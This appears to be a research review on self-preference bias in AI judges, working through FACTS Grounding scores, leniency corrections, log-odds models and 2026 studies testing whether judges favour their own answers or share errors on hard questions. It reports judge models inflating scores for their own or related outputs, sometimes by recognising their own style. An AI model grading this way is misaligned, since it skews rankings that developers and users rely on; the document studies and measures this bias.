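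| Candidate | Developer | Grounding score | Relative among the judges |
|---|---|---:|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | 74.2 | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Google | 69.9 | Is a judge |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | 69.6 | Is a judge |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | 69.0 | Yes |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | Anthropic | 62.1 | No |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet Thinking | Anthropic | 61.8 | No |
| Grok 4 | xAI | 54.7 | No |

In the first version, all nine candidates came from companies with a judge on the panel, but the list now includes four Claude models and two Grok models, whose companies have none. Models from the judges' companies take the top four places, and the highest-scoring Claude is almost seven points below them. This does not prove favouritism, since the two lowest scores also belong to models from a judge's company, OpenAI's o3 (36.2) and o4-mini (29.3). But favouritism is now harder to rule out, because each judge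 has half of the weight instead of a third. The paper reports only the two judges' combined scores, so readers cannot compare how GPT-5 scored Google's models with how Gemini 2.5 Flash scored OpenAI's.

By March 2026 a newer OpenAI model, GPT-5.2, led the grounding leaderboard with 76.17%, according to The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026). A perfect candidate could expect 78%, so most of the 24 points that GPT-5.2 missed may come from good answers that the judges wrongly failed. Google DeepMind's *Evals*, a list of the company's benchmarks, describes the grounding part of the new suite as the replacement for the original benchmark. DeepMind does not appear to have announced any further change of judges since December 2025, so the two judges may still be models from 2025, even when they score newer models.

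### The case for one judge

Two of the other benchmarks in the suite each use a single judge model instead of a panel. Gemini 2.0 Flash judges FACTS Search, which tests how well models use a web search tool. FACTS Parametric consists of 2,104 short factual questions that models must answer from memory. Gemini 2.5 Pro grades each answer three times against a reference answer, and the benchmark averages the three grades.

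For FACTS Parametric, Cheng and colleagues compared a single Gemini judge with a panel of Gemini 2.5 Pro, OpenAI's o3 and xAI's Grok 4, each giving one grade. They found the same trends and rankings both ways, and kept the single judge because it was simpler to maintain.

This is reasonable for short answers with a reference, where the judge has little to decide, but it is weak evidence that Gemini is not biased towards related models. Gemini 3 Pro leads Grok 4, the best model from another company, by about 18 points, and no plausible bias could reverse that order. A bias of a point or two could easily change the order further down, where Gemini 2.5 Flash is 0.1 points ahead of Claude 4.5 Opus. Cheng and colleagues give no scores from the mixed panel, so the size of any shift is unknown. Gemini 2.5 Pro also drafted the reference answers using a search tool, before people checked and corrected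 them.

Tamber and colleagues made a fuller comparison, on longer text. They had developed FaithJudge for a leaderboard run by the company Vectara. Before the judge grades an answer, FaithJudge shows it other models' answers based on the same source, with human notes on their errors. FaithBench has ten summaries of each of its 75 articles, so the judge can use nine annotated summaries when grading the tenth. OpenAI's o3-mini, set to high reasoning effort, reached a balanced accuracy of 84.0% with FaithJudge, compared with 68.8% with the FACTS Grounding prompt and no examples.

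They then tried panels like the one in FACTS Grounding. A majority vote of GPT-4o and two open models, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.3, got 80.7%, slightly better than GPT-4o's 79.5% alone. Adding o3-mini to the vote lowered the result to 80.2%, well below o3-mini's score alone. Ties counted as fails, so a pass from o3-mini, the strongest judge, stood only if at least two of the other three also passed the answer.

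A panel of more evenly matched judges did better. Tamber and colleagues combined o3-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick and tested them on four sets of answers: two of summaries, one of answers to questions, and one of business descriptions written from structured data. The figures are balanced accuracy in percent. The FaithBench figures are lower than before because this test included the borderline summaries.

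| Answers | o3-mini alone | Majority vote of three |
|---|---:|---:|
| Descriptions of businesses | 85.1 | 85.8 |
| Answers to questions | 85.4 | 83.8 |
| Summaries from RAGTruth | 84.9 | 88.0 |
| Summaries from FaithBench | 77.6 | 79.1 |

The vote won on three of the four sets, by at most 3.1 points, but Tamber and colleagues kept o3-mini as their only judge to avoid paying for the other two. That choice seems reasonable, because the annotated examples had raised o3-mini's accuracy on the clear-cut FaithBench summaries by 15 points, several times what two more judges added on any set.

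Their single judge would still be a poor choice if it favoured its own answers, so they also had each of the three judges grade all three models, on 511 responses each. The judges flagged an average of 68 of their own responses as containing invented material, and an average of 70.5 of another model's. As in the Alder and Birch table, differences in the models' quality and the judges' severity largely cancel, which leaves a bonus of 0.4 percentage points for a judge's own responses. Gemini ranked o3-mini above itself, while the other two judges put Gemini first. Three judges are too few to establish whether judges favour themselves, and an average can hide biases that run in opposite directions. FaithJudge also gives a judge less freedom than FACTS Grounding does, because the judge sees other answers drawn from the same source in which people have already marked the errors.

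## What averaging does to self-preference: the FACTS scores worked through

Jacovi and colleagues' paper on the first version of FACTS Grounding gives every judge's score for every candidate. These scores can be used to estimate how much Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own answers, and how much of that preference remained after averaging. The paper gives a single summary figure for self-preference. The other FACTS estimates below are this report's own calculations from the published scores.

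### How much of a bonus survives

The equation for Alder and Birch carries over with two small changes. Leniency, the opposite of severity, makes the signs simpler, and the bonus b now also covers relatives of the judge:

score = candidate's quality + judge's leniency + b if the judge is the candidate or a relative

Suppose three companies each have one judge on a panel, with leniencies L1, L2 and L3. A candidate of quality Q from the first company gets Q + L1 + b from its own company's judge, Q + L2 from the second judge and Q + L3 from the third. The mean is

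Q + (L1 + L2 + L3)/3 + b/3

A candidate from a fourth company gets the same mean without the b/3. The leniency term is identical for every candidate, so it shifts all the scores equally and cannot change their order. The bonus can change the order, because only candidates from a judge's company receive it. With two judges, the bonus adds b/2 to the mean. If b is 3 points, a model from a judge's company gains 3 points under a single judge, 1.5 under a panel of two and 1 under a panel of three.

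Averaging cancels favouritism among the companies on the panel only if their judges' bonuses are equal. Otherwise, a company whose judge adds 6 points still gains 2 points on a company whose judge adds none.

"Quality" in this model means whatever all the judges reward, which may differ from what people would reward. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark for testing judges, the five best judges agreed with one another (kappa 0.46) more than they agreed with people (0.28). If all the judges on a panel give higher scores to the same style of answer, that style is part of "quality" in the equation.

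### Estimating the bonus from nine scores

Three of the nine candidates on the first FACTS leaderboard were also its judges. The table gives their final scores, averaged over the public and private questions, with each model's score for itself in bold.

| Candidate | Gemini 1.5 Pro as judge | GPT-4o as judge | Claude 3.5 Sonnet as judge | Mean |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | **86.95** | 72.00 | 81.10 | 80.0 |
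| GPT-4o | 85.90 | **72.80** | 77.65 | 78.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.65 | 69.75 | **83.85** | 79.4 |

At first sight GPT-4o looks like the opposite of a narcissist, since it gave its own answers 13 points less than Gemini gave them. But GPT-4o was severe with everyone. The average bonus comes from comparing the three bold scores with the other six:

mean of the own scores = (86.95 + 72.80 + 83.85) / 3 = 81.20

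mean of the others = (72.00 + 81.10 + 85.90 + 77.65 + 84.65 + 69.75) / 6 = 78.51

b = 81.20 − 78.51 = 2.69

This works because each judge gives, and each candidate receives, one of the three own scores and two of the six others. Every model's quality and leniency therefore have the same weight in both means and cancel in the subtraction. If the judges have different bonuses, the result is their average. *Who Judges Matters* uses the same subtraction for its overall measure of family preference.

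Before disqualifications, the same calculation gives 2.01. Nearly all of the difference comes from one candidate on the private questions. There, disqualification cut the score Claude 3.5 Sonnet received from Gemini by 6.4 points and from GPT-4o by 6.0, but the score it gave itself by only 1.2. Claude must already have failed most of the disqualified answers as ungrounded, while the other two judges had passed them. Disqualification therefore hid that Claude had graded its own answers more strictly than the other judges had. This makes 2.0 the better estimate of self-preference in the grounding verdicts, and 2.7 the better estimate of the advantage in the published scores.

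Jacovi and colleagues report that models rated their own outputs 3.23% higher than those of other models, but they don't give a formula. The 3.23% doesn't match a relative increase, since 2.69 is 3.4% of 78.51, and the figure before disqualifications is 2.5%. Still, the average bonus is between two and three and a half points by all of these estimates.

### A small bonus between close scores

A third of 2.69 is 0.90, which is more than the 0.6 points separating the three candidates' averages. If a fourth company had submitted a model exactly as good as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it would have averaged 78.5 instead of 79.4 and finished below GPT-4o. The judges' errors also shrink real differences in quality to less than half their size, so the model's share of grounded answers would have had to be about two percentage points higher to match Claude's average.

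Jacovi and colleagues give each of these averages a 95% interval of about 1.9 points either way, roughly twice the 0.9-point bonus that remains from self-preference. Using four times as many questions would shrink the interval to about 1 point either way but leave the bonus at 0.9. A larger benchmark can therefore eventually rank closely matched models with confidence and still rank a model from outside the judges' families too low.

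On the second leaderboard, which does include outsiders, averaging the two judges' scores leaves half of any bonus. If b were still 2.7, models from Google and OpenAI would gain about 1.3 points. That is far less than the 6.9 points between Gemini 3 Pro and the best Claude in the results from Cheng and colleagues, which would take a bonus of nearly 14 points to explain. For a closer pair, such as GPT-5 mini at 58.3 and Claude 4 Sonnet at 56.1, a bonus of 4.4 points would account for the whole gap.

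*EduIllustrate* (2026), a benchmark of illustrated explanations for school problems, gives some idea of whether the bonus could have been as large as 14. Its two judges, Gemini 3.0 Pro and GPT-5, come from the same two companies. They graded explanations by five models for the same 20 problems, on a scale from 0 to 100. The means in the last column are calculated from their scores.

| Candidate | Gemini 3.0 Pro as judge | GPT-5 as judge | Mean |
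|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 88.8 | 79.6 | 84.2 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 81.2 | 78.8 | 80.0 |
| GPT-5 | 61.2 | 81.8 | 71.5 |
| Qwen 3.5-35B | 67.8 | 74.6 | 71.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63.4 | 72.8 | 68.1 |

The subtraction used for Alder and Birch gives (88.8 − 79.6) + (81.8 − 61.2) = 29.8 points for the two bonuses together, or 14.9 each. This estimate is too high because the two judges use the scale differently. Among the three outsiders, Gemini's scores span 17.8 points and GPT-5's only 6.0.

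A fairer method compares each judge's own answers with those of an outside model that the other judge rated about the same. GPT-5 rated Gemini 0.8 points above Kimi, while Gemini rated itself 7.6 above Kimi, which suggests a self-preference bonus of 6.8 points. Gemini rated GPT-5 below Claude by 2.2 points, while GPT-5 rated itself 9.0 above Claude, which suggests a bonus of 11.2. Averaging the two judges' scores halves GPT-5's bonus to 5.6 points, and without it GPT-5 would fall from third place to last, where the Gemini judge had ranked it.

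*EduIllustrate* chose Gemini as its main judge because Gemini's self-preference was smaller and did not change the ranking. That holds by this estimate too, but barely, because a single judge keeps its whole bonus, and 6.8 points of Gemini's 7.6-point lead over Kimi would be bonus. These numbers are rough because they come from only 20 problems, and grading illustrated explanations depends more on taste than checking sentences against a document does. Still, they show that we can't safely assume a bonus of 2 or 3 points for every benchmark.

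### Dropping a model's own judge

If self-preference is the problem, why not leave each model's own judge out of its average? On the FACTS scores, this gives

Gemini 1.5 Pro: (72.00 + 81.10) / 2 = 76.55

GPT-4o: (85.90 + 77.65) / 2 = 81.78

Claude 3.5 Sonnet: (84.65 + 69.75) / 2 = 77.20

GPT-4o moves from last place to first and leads by more than four points, even though its answers haven't changed. Its average no longer includes scores from the most severe judge, GPT-4o itself, while Gemini's no longer includes scores from the most lenient one. Differences in leniency didn't favor any candidate when all three judges scored everyone, but now a different pair scores each candidate.

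The remedy is to estimate each judge's leniency and correct for it. Only the six scores that judges gave to other models are safe to use, since the other three may include a bonus. They contain three comparisons between judges:

- On Gemini's answers, Claude scored 81.10 − 72.00 = 9.10 points higher than GPT-4o.
- On GPT-4o's answers, Gemini scored 85.90 − 77.65 = 8.25 points higher than Claude.
- On Claude's answers, Gemini scored 84.65 − 69.75 = 14.90 points higher than GPT-4o.

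Let leniency be the distance from an average judge, so that the three values add up to zero. The best fit by least squares is then a judge's total lead over the other two, divided by three:

Gemini: (8.25 + 14.90) / 3 = +7.72

GPT-4o: (−9.10 − 14.90) / 3 = −8.00

Claude: (9.10 − 8.25) / 3 = +0.28

The three judges' leniencies add up to zero and Gemini's is 7.72, so the other two judges have an average leniency of −7.72/2, or −3.86. Gemini's average without its own judge is therefore 3.86 points too low. The correction for any model is to add half of the dropped judge's leniency to the model's average.

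| Candidate | Published mean | Own judge dropped | Correction | Corrected score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 80.0 | 76.55 | +3.86 | 80.4 |
| GPT-4o | 78.8 | 81.78 | −4.00 | 77.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 79.4 | 77.20 | +0.14 | 77.3 |

Gemini is back in first place, and Claude has dropped behind GPT-4o. The corrected scores also let us estimate each judge's bonus separately, by subtracting the candidate's corrected score and the judge's leniency from the score it gave itself. For Claude this is 83.85 − 77.34 − 0.28 = 6.2. For GPT-4o it is 3.0, and for Gemini it is −1.2, meaning that Gemini scored itself slightly low. The three average 2.7, as they should. A third of each bonus equals the difference between the published and corrected scores, so dropping the judge with this correction is the same as subtracting the part of the bonus that remained after averaging.

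If these unequal bonuses are right, averaging left Claude with an advantage of about 2.5 points over Gemini, more than the gap between first and third place among these candidates. In *Play Favorites*, Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025) independently support part of this pattern. They had three people rate each of 5,364 answers from nine models, and tested whether each model as judge scored its own answers higher than the human ratings would predict. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did. Two older Claude models showed almost no bias, and Llama 3 8B was biased against itself. They did not test a Gemini model. In the story-element experiment, Chae and colleagues also found that the bonus varied widely between judges, with a standard deviation of 0.41 to 0.63 points on a seven-point scale, depending on which quality was graded.

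Recent panels show the same problem with other judges. In the medical study *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower than the outside judges did, on a scale from 0 to 5, but ranked them 2.22 places higher. Leaving Terra's scores out of the average for its own answers would therefore raise that average, even though Terra favours itself.

A lenient judge causes the opposite error. *Re-Search* (2026), which tests models in a questioning game, has three judges, one of which, Gemma-4-31B, rates every model about 1.2 points higher than the other two judges do. Removing it from Gemma's own score would lower that score by 0.4 points even if Gemma had no self-preference. Another judge, GPT-OSS-120B, favoured its own family by 0.33 points, which adds 0.11 to a mean of three. *Re-Search* also recomputed the scores without related judges, but its firmest evidence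 is that GPT-5.4 came first under each of the three judges separately, so it would still lead with any choice of judges from this panel.

### Three models are not many

The corrected FACTS scores look more precise than they are. The additive model has eight unknowns (three qualities, three bonuses and two independent leniencies) and only nine scores, so there is only one check on its fit, and the result is not reassuring. If Claude is 9.10 points more lenient than GPT-4o, and Gemini is 8.25 points more lenient than Claude, Gemini should be 17.35 points more lenient than GPT-4o, but the direct comparison gives 14.90. The discrepancy of 2.45 is almost as large as the average bonus.

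Repeating the calculation on each half of the questions gives another idea of the noise.

| | Public questions | Private questions |
|---|---:|---:|
| Average bonus | 1.9 | 3.5 |
| Gemini's bonus for itself | −1.4 | −1.0 |
| GPT-4o's bonus for itself | 0.4 | 5.7 |
| Claude's bonus for itself | 6.8 | 5.7 |
| Corrected score, Gemini 1.5 Pro | 81.3 | 79.5 |
| Corrected score, GPT-4o | 78.0 | 77.5 |
| Corrected score, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 79.6 | 75.1 |

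Claude shows self-preference in both halves, Gemini shows it in neither, and GPT-4o's could be anything from negligible to large. Gemini ranks first before and after the correction, but GPT-4o and Claude swap places. The correction is good evidence that Claude's published score was too high, but poor evidence that GPT-4o was the better model. In the scores before disqualifications, Claude stays ahead of GPT-4o even after the correction, by 80.8 to 78.8.

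### When leniency depends on the candidate

A deeper problem is that a judge's leniency varies with the model it is scoring. The Gemini judge scored the leader, Gemini 2.0 Flash Experimental, 10.6 points higher than the GPT-4o judge did, but it scored o1-mini, near the bottom, 21.9 points higher.

The judges' error rates on human-labelled answers predict this. Gemini's pass rate as a judge was 12 percentage points higher than GPT-4o's for good answers and 24 points higher for bad ones. The gap between the two judges' scores must therefore widen as a candidate gives more bad answers, even if neither judge favours any candidate.

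A correction based on the three strong models is therefore inaccurate for weak ones. Gemini and Claude gave o1-mini an average of 67.85. Based on the leniencies above, GPT-4o should have given it 12 points less, or 55.85, but it gave 50.3. The correction would make this shortfall of more than 5 points look like bias against a related model, when most of it arises because GPT-4o grades more severely as answers get worse.

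A judge that is harsher on weak work can also appear to favour itself when it is the strongest candidate. *Evaluating Communicative Success in Machine-Translated Conversation* (2026) compared Gemini 3.1 Pro as judge with two neutral judges, Grok 4.3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Gemini scored its own translations 0.3 points higher than Grok did and 2.4 points lower than DeepSeek did. It scored translations by two weaker models 10 to 22 points lower than the neutral judges did. Under the additive model, this larger gap would count as Gemini's normal severity, and Gemini would appear to have favoured itself by at least 7 points, but a judge that is harsher on weak work would produce the same scores.

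One solution is to give each judge its own scale. Spiliopoulou and colleagues multiply the human rating by a number specific to the judge before adding leniency and bonuses. A judge that spreads candidates widely gets a larger multiplier. This method requires human ratings of the answers being compared, and DeepMind did not publish them for its leaderboard.

Another solution comes from educational testing, where examiners differ in severity too. Rasch models, named after the Danish statistician Georg Rasch, add and subtract on the scale of log-odds instead of percentage points. For a pass/fail verdict, the simplest version is

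log(chance of a pass / chance of a fail) = candidate's quality − judge's severity

*Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) uses a version for five-point ratings of summaries and adds terms for the aspect rated and for the step from each rating to the next. In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva (2026) fitted such models to nine language models' ratings of hate speech and found that the language models differed from human raters in severity and in how they used the rating scale.

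Log-odds suit the FACTS scores much better than points do. The gap between Gemini and GPT-4o as judges is 0.75 for Gemini 2.0 Flash Experimental and 0.94 for o1-mini, so it grows by a quarter instead of doubling. GPT-4o's apparent bias against o1-mini shrinks to about 1 point. When the correction for the three judges is redone in log-odds and converted back to percentages, Gemini scores 80.8, GPT-4o 78.5 and Claude 78.0, the same order as before. The average bonus is 0.18, or roughly 3 points for a model scoring 78%. The simple arithmetic was therefore good enough for three candidates this close in quality.

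The log-odds version also gives a rough test of whether the bonus extends to a judge's relatives, as DeepMind feared when it chose its judges. The other six candidates on the leaderboard were all relatives of a judge, and their average bonus was about zero. Claude 3.5 Sonnet seems to have favoured Claude 3.5 Haiku by about 4 points, GPT-4o was close to neutral towards OpenAI's other three models, and Gemini 1.5 Pro marked the two Flash models down slightly. Gemini's apparent penalty may be a ceiling effect, since it failed about 5% of good answers whoever wrote them. These scores support a bonus of 2 or 3 points for a judge's own answers, but they don't support assuming that every relative gets it too.

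## A 2026 re-test: do judges favour themselves or misjudge hard questions?

A judge might give its own answers 2 or 3 extra points because it recognises its own writing and prefers it. It might also make a mistake when answering and then miss it when judging, which would raise its score just as much. For some years researchers paid more attention to recognition, largely because of an experiment with news summaries.

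### Recognising one's own summaries

In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024), Panickssery, Bowman and Feng had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and the small open model Llama 2 7B summarise 2,000 news articles that already had human-written summaries. Each model then saw unlabelled pairs of summaries, one of them its own. In one test it was asked to pick the better summary, and in another to pick the one it had written. GPT-4 identified its own summary 73.5% of the time.

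All three models also tended to prefer their own summaries. There were no human ratings to show whether they were right, but comparing two models' choices partly makes up for this. If GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 agreed about quality and GPT-4 chose its own summary 60% of the time, GPT-3.5 would choose its own 40% of the time. Their actual figures added up to more than 100%, so on some articles both models must have preferred their own summaries. The subtraction for Alder and Birch removes the effect of quality in the same way.

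Panickssery and colleagues then trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own summaries, using 500 articles, and accuracy rose above 90%. A model's preference for its own summaries increased roughly linearly with its ability to recognise them. Models trained on unrelated tasks, such as comparing lengths or counting vowels, showed the same relationship. This is some evidence that recognition causes preference, though the researchers wrote that their experiments could not fully establish it. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) raises a simpler possibility, that a model rates a certain style highly and therefore writes in it. It would then also favour any rival that wrote in that style.

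### When a judge is right to prefer itself

A more basic objection is that the best model in a comparison should usually prefer its own answers, because they usually are better. With summaries it is hard to check. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, therefore used mathematics problems (MATH500), multiple-choice questions (MMLU) and programming tasks (MBPP+), where a program can check the answers. Eleven judges compared their own answers with those of seven other models. For the pairs in which exactly one answer was right, they calculated two figures:

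legitimate share = votes for the judge's own right answers / all votes for its own answers

harmful rate = votes for the judge's own wrong answers / all pairs in which its own answer is wrong

A judge can have a high legitimate share and a high harmful rate at once. Suppose a judge's own answer is right in 960 of 1,000 such pairs and wrong in 40. It votes for itself in 950 of the 960 and in 34 of the 40. Its legitimate share is 950/984, or 96.5%, and its harmful rate is 34/40, or 85%. These invented figures are close to the real ones for Qwen2.5-72B, a large open model from Alibaba, which had a legitimate share of 96.57% and a harmful rate of 86% on MATH500.

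The effect of the harmful rate on a ranking depends on how often the judge is wrong. The invented judge gives itself 984 wins when it deserves 960, which inflates its score by only 2.4 percentage points. A judge that was wrong half the time would inflate its score far more at the same harmful rate.

Chen and colleagues found that stronger models were wrong less often but had higher harmful rates when they were wrong. Mahbub and Feng (2025), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, found a similar pattern with questions on passages of about 4,200 words. DeepSeek-V3, the strongest of their five judges, gave itself a win rate of 73%, compared with 66% according to the answer key. Pombal and colleagues have since adapted the harmful rate to yes-or-no criteria.

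### The questions a judge cannot answer

Even a harmful rate of 86% may not be favouritism. The model got those problems wrong, quite possibly because it couldn't solve them, and then had to grade two solutions to the same problems. It might have judged just as badly if another model had written the wrong solution. The results from Chen and colleagues already suggested this, since models that solved more problems were also more accurate judges, with correlations of 0.71 to 0.90 on the three tests.

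Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues tested this explanation in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, a paper for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML. They took questions that the judge had got wrong and a rival had got right, and found another model that had also got them wrong. This other model acts as a stand-in for the judge. The judge compares its own wrong answer with the rival's right one, and then compares the stand-in's wrong answer with the same right one. The measure is the difference in its votes, averaged over questions:

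excess = chance of a vote for the judge's own wrong answer − chance of a vote for the stand-in's wrong answer

For example, suppose the right answer to a problem is 12, the judge answered 14 and the stand-in answered 15. The judge gives its own solution a 60% chance of being better than the rival's, and gives the stand-in's solution a 52% chance. Without the stand-in, the judge would look heavily biased. The 52% shows that it can barely grade this problem, and that only 8 points of the 60 can come from the answer being its own. When several stand-ins were available, Roytburg and colleagues averaged over them. They also ran each comparison in both orders.

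They used this control to repeat the three earlier studies described above and one by Zhi-Yuan Chen and colleagues on open-ended tasks. The table shows six of the 54 results. Its third column is the first percentage minus the excess.

| Judge and test | Votes for its own wrong answer (%) | Votes for a stand-in's wrong answer (%) | Excess (points) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4, CNN/DailyMail news summaries | 49.2 | 67.0 | −17.8 |
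| Llama 3.1 8B, QuALITY (long passages) | 33.5 | 41.1 | −7.6 |
| Gemma 2 27B, MATH500 | 42.7 | 41.3 | 1.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, AlpacaEval (open-ended requests) | 39.1 | 32.3 | 6.8 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, MMLU | 62.0 | 42.7 | 19.3 |
| Gemma 2 9B, AlpacaEval | 43.5 | 20.6 | 22.9 |

On QuALITY, Llama 3.1 8B voted for its own wrong answers a third of the time, which had counted as self-preference. But it voted for other models' wrong answers even more often, so there is no sign that it favoured itself. Gemma 2 9B's uncorrected rate on AlpacaEval was only somewhat higher, but more than half of it remains after the control.

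The control is weaker where no program can check the answers. On AlpacaEval, a "wrong" answer is one that at least two of three outside models judged worse than the rival's. It might be slightly or much worse, and the stand-in's answer may not be equally bad. This matters most for the news summaries, where GPT-4's stand-ins were DeepSeek-V3 and two large models based on Llama 3.1, all more recent than GPT-4. If their losing summaries were better than GPT-4's, GPT-4 was right to vote for them more often. The result of −17.8 points is therefore poor evidence that GPT-4 was biased against itself, though it weakens the original case for self-preference.

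### What the 89.6% refers to

Roytburg and colleagues summarise their results with two percentages, but they describe the second differently in the abstract and the main text. According to the abstract, 51% of the earlier findings remain statistically significant, and these cover 89.6% of all the self-preference. According to the introduction, judges' difficulty with the questions accounts for 89.6% of measured self-preference. The conclusion matches the introduction, giving 10.4% as the part that exceeds the control.

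The paper's table of results supports its introduction and conclusion. Of the 54 rows, 28 (51.9%) remain significant. Over the 50 rows that don't involve news summaries, the excess is on average 89.6% lower than the uncorrected rate, so most of the original self-preference disappeared.

The calculation starts by treating every vote for a judge's own wrong answer as self-preference, as if an unbiased judge would never make an error. It also counts a row below zero as more than 100% explained. Even when read correctly, then, it doesn't show that self-preference is a tenth as large as previously thought. Simple averages over the same 50 rows are easier to interpret. Judges voted for their own wrong answers 38.8% of the time and for other models' wrong answers 34.0% of the time. The difference is 4.8 percentage points, so a wrong answer got about a seventh more votes when the judge had written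 it.

The excess grows with model size, which that average doesn't show. On MMLU, it rises steadily for the Qwen2.5 models, from 2.8 points for the version with 3 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) to 19.3 points for the one with 72 billion. On AlpacaEval, it is about zero for the three smallest Qwen models and 11.9 points for the largest one tested. Benchmark designers usually choose large models as judges, so the average over all sizes probably understates the problem for benchmarks. But the largest judges also make the fewest errors, which leaves less data to study. The 20.0-point excess for Qwen2.5-72B on MATH500 is based on only 20 wrong answers.

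Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, reached a similar conclusion about strong models with a different method. They paired equally good answers, so that a judge would have no reason to prefer its own. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored every answer out of 10, and two answers counted as equal if their average scores were within 0.25 points. Among 20 models, the more capable ones were often no less biased, and sometimes more so. The pairs are less equal than the 0.25-point limit suggests, because the two scoring models' scores for the same answer differed by 0.54 points on average. Three experts who grouped answers by quality agreed with 79.8% of the classifications in a set of cases chosen to be difficult.

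### Is the remainder really favouritism?

Some of the excess can still come from the judge's mistaken belief about the right answer rather than from favouritism. Suppose the right option in a multiple-choice question is A, the judge chose B and the stand-in chose C. When judging, the model may vote for B because it still thinks B is correct, in which case it would vote for anyone who chose B.

Roytburg and colleagues checked this by using only stand-ins that had given the same wrong answer as the judge. Averaged over the three tests with checkable answers, the excess fell from 12.8 to 7.9 points for Qwen2.5-72B, barely changed for Qwen2.5-32B (from 11.6 to 11.8), and rose from 4.4 to 13.5 for Llama 3.3 70B. Agreement with the answer may explain part of the remainder for some judges, but the samples are small and the pattern is inconsistent.

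The control also casts doubt on a popular remedy, having judges reason step by step before the verdict. Chen and colleagues had found that judges voted for their own wrong answers less often when they did this. In the re-run, reasoning reduced the excess for Llama 3.3 70B on MMLU from 23.3 to 9.7 points, but the excess for Qwen2.5-14B on MATH500 rose from −2.8 to 18.4. Reasoning may make a judge more accurate overall without making it less biased toward its own answers.

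### What this means for a panel

The 2.7-point bonus in the FACTS Grounding scores should not be cut by 90%, because errors that affect all models equally already cancel in that estimate. But errors on hard questions don't affect all models equally. A judge's own wrong answers are all to questions it got wrong, while other models' wrong answers include some to questions it got right.

To see how much this matters, suppose Alder and Birch each answer 100 questions and get 20 wrong, including 8 that both get wrong. As judges, both pass every right answer. They also pass half of the wrong answers to questions they got wrong themselves, but only a tenth of the wrong answers to questions they got right. Their verdicts don't depend on who wrote the answer.

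Alder passes 80 right answers and 10 wrong ones of its own, a score of 90. It passes Birch's 80 right answers, 4 of the 8 wrong ones on the questions they both failed, and an average of 1.2 of the other 12, a score of 85.2. Birch's scores are the mirror image. The subtraction gives

(90 − 85.2) − (85.2 − 90) = 9.6

or 4.8 points each, even though neither judge favours itself. The additive model from the FACTS calculation would report this as a self-preference bonus. So the 2.7 points could come partly or wholly from judges who misread a document twice, first when answering and again when grading. The published scores cannot settle this, because they don't show which questions each model failed.

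These 4.8 points affect the ranking in the same way as a bonus from favouritism, and averaging or dropping a model's own judge would reduce either one. But the cause does affect which other models gain. If a model from another company failed exactly the same 20 questions as Alder, Alder as judge would pass 10 of that model's wrong answers too, giving it the same advantage though it is unrelated to any judge. A rule that only excludes judges from the candidate's own company would not remove this advantage.

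The cause also determines which other remedies can work. A reference answer or a judge that knows the subject better should help if judges can't answer the questions, while hiding the author should help if they favour answers because of who wrote them.

### What hiding the names can do

Naming the author of a text can bias a judge. In the news-summary experiment, Panickssery and colleagues labelled summaries with the right or wrong author. On one of the two collections, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 each preferred whichever summary had its own name on it. On the other, the labels made no clear difference.

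Chae and colleagues tested labels more carefully in an August 2026 study in which models graded lists of story elements. For each of ten judges, they formed 40 pairs, each matching one of the judge's own selections with another model's selection that the judge had graded nearly the same. The judge then graded each selection three times as "your own selection" and three times as the work of "another language model". Grades were 0.43 points higher under the first label than under the second, on a scale from 1 to 7. Compared with their grades without labels, six of the ten judges graded higher under the first label and lower under the second. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, went up by 0.30 and down by 0.34. Claude Opus 4.7 only raised its grades for work labelled as its own, and GPT-5.5 only lowered them for work labelled as another model's.

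They repeated the test with 90 research proposals, graded from 1 to 10. The label "your own" raised the overall grade by 0.20 points and the grade for novelty by 0.24, but lowered the grade for feasibility by 0.12. The label therefore has a smaller effect on ordinary prose, and it does not always raise grades. The effect is still a good reason to remove authorship labels, since removing them has no downside.

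Removing the labels doesn't remove self-preference. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* covers eight current models that answered 620 questions from practising doctors and then ranked one another's answers. With names hidden, all eight judges ranked their own answers higher than outside judges did, by an average of 1.22 places out of eight. When the researchers revealed the names for 200 of the questions, the bias shrank by 0.09 places. This seems to conflict with the label experiment, which may be because the labels were different. Chae and colleagues told each judge which work was its own, whereas these judges saw model names, which may carry a reputation and which a judge may not connect with itself.

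These medical rankings show that the bias persists in 2026 models (most of the judges in the re-test by Roytburg and colleagues were open models from 2024), but not what causes it. Random errors would not make all eight judges favour themselves, but mistakes that models make when answering and repeat when judging could. If a model recommends the wrong drug and later ranks that answer highly, outside judges that don't make the same mistake will rank it lower, and the difference will count as self-preference.

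Writing style may also cause self-preference, since hiding names leaves the style intact, as *K-Bench* (2026) notes about its own judges. Mahbub and Feng tried to disguise the style by replacing two words of the judge's own answer with synonyms, which human raters found did not affect quality. The judges became worse at recognising their answers and voted for their own wrong ones less often. *Who Judges Matters* tests another proposed cause, that judges favour text they can easily predict.

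They then tried a more thorough disguise and had the judge paraphrase the rival's answer, which put both answers in the judge's style and should have removed any stylistic reason to prefer its own. But both recognition and harmful self-preference increased. The main difference left was what the two answers claimed, and the judge picked the one it agreed with. Rewording can't hide that difference, because the judge has to grade the claims.

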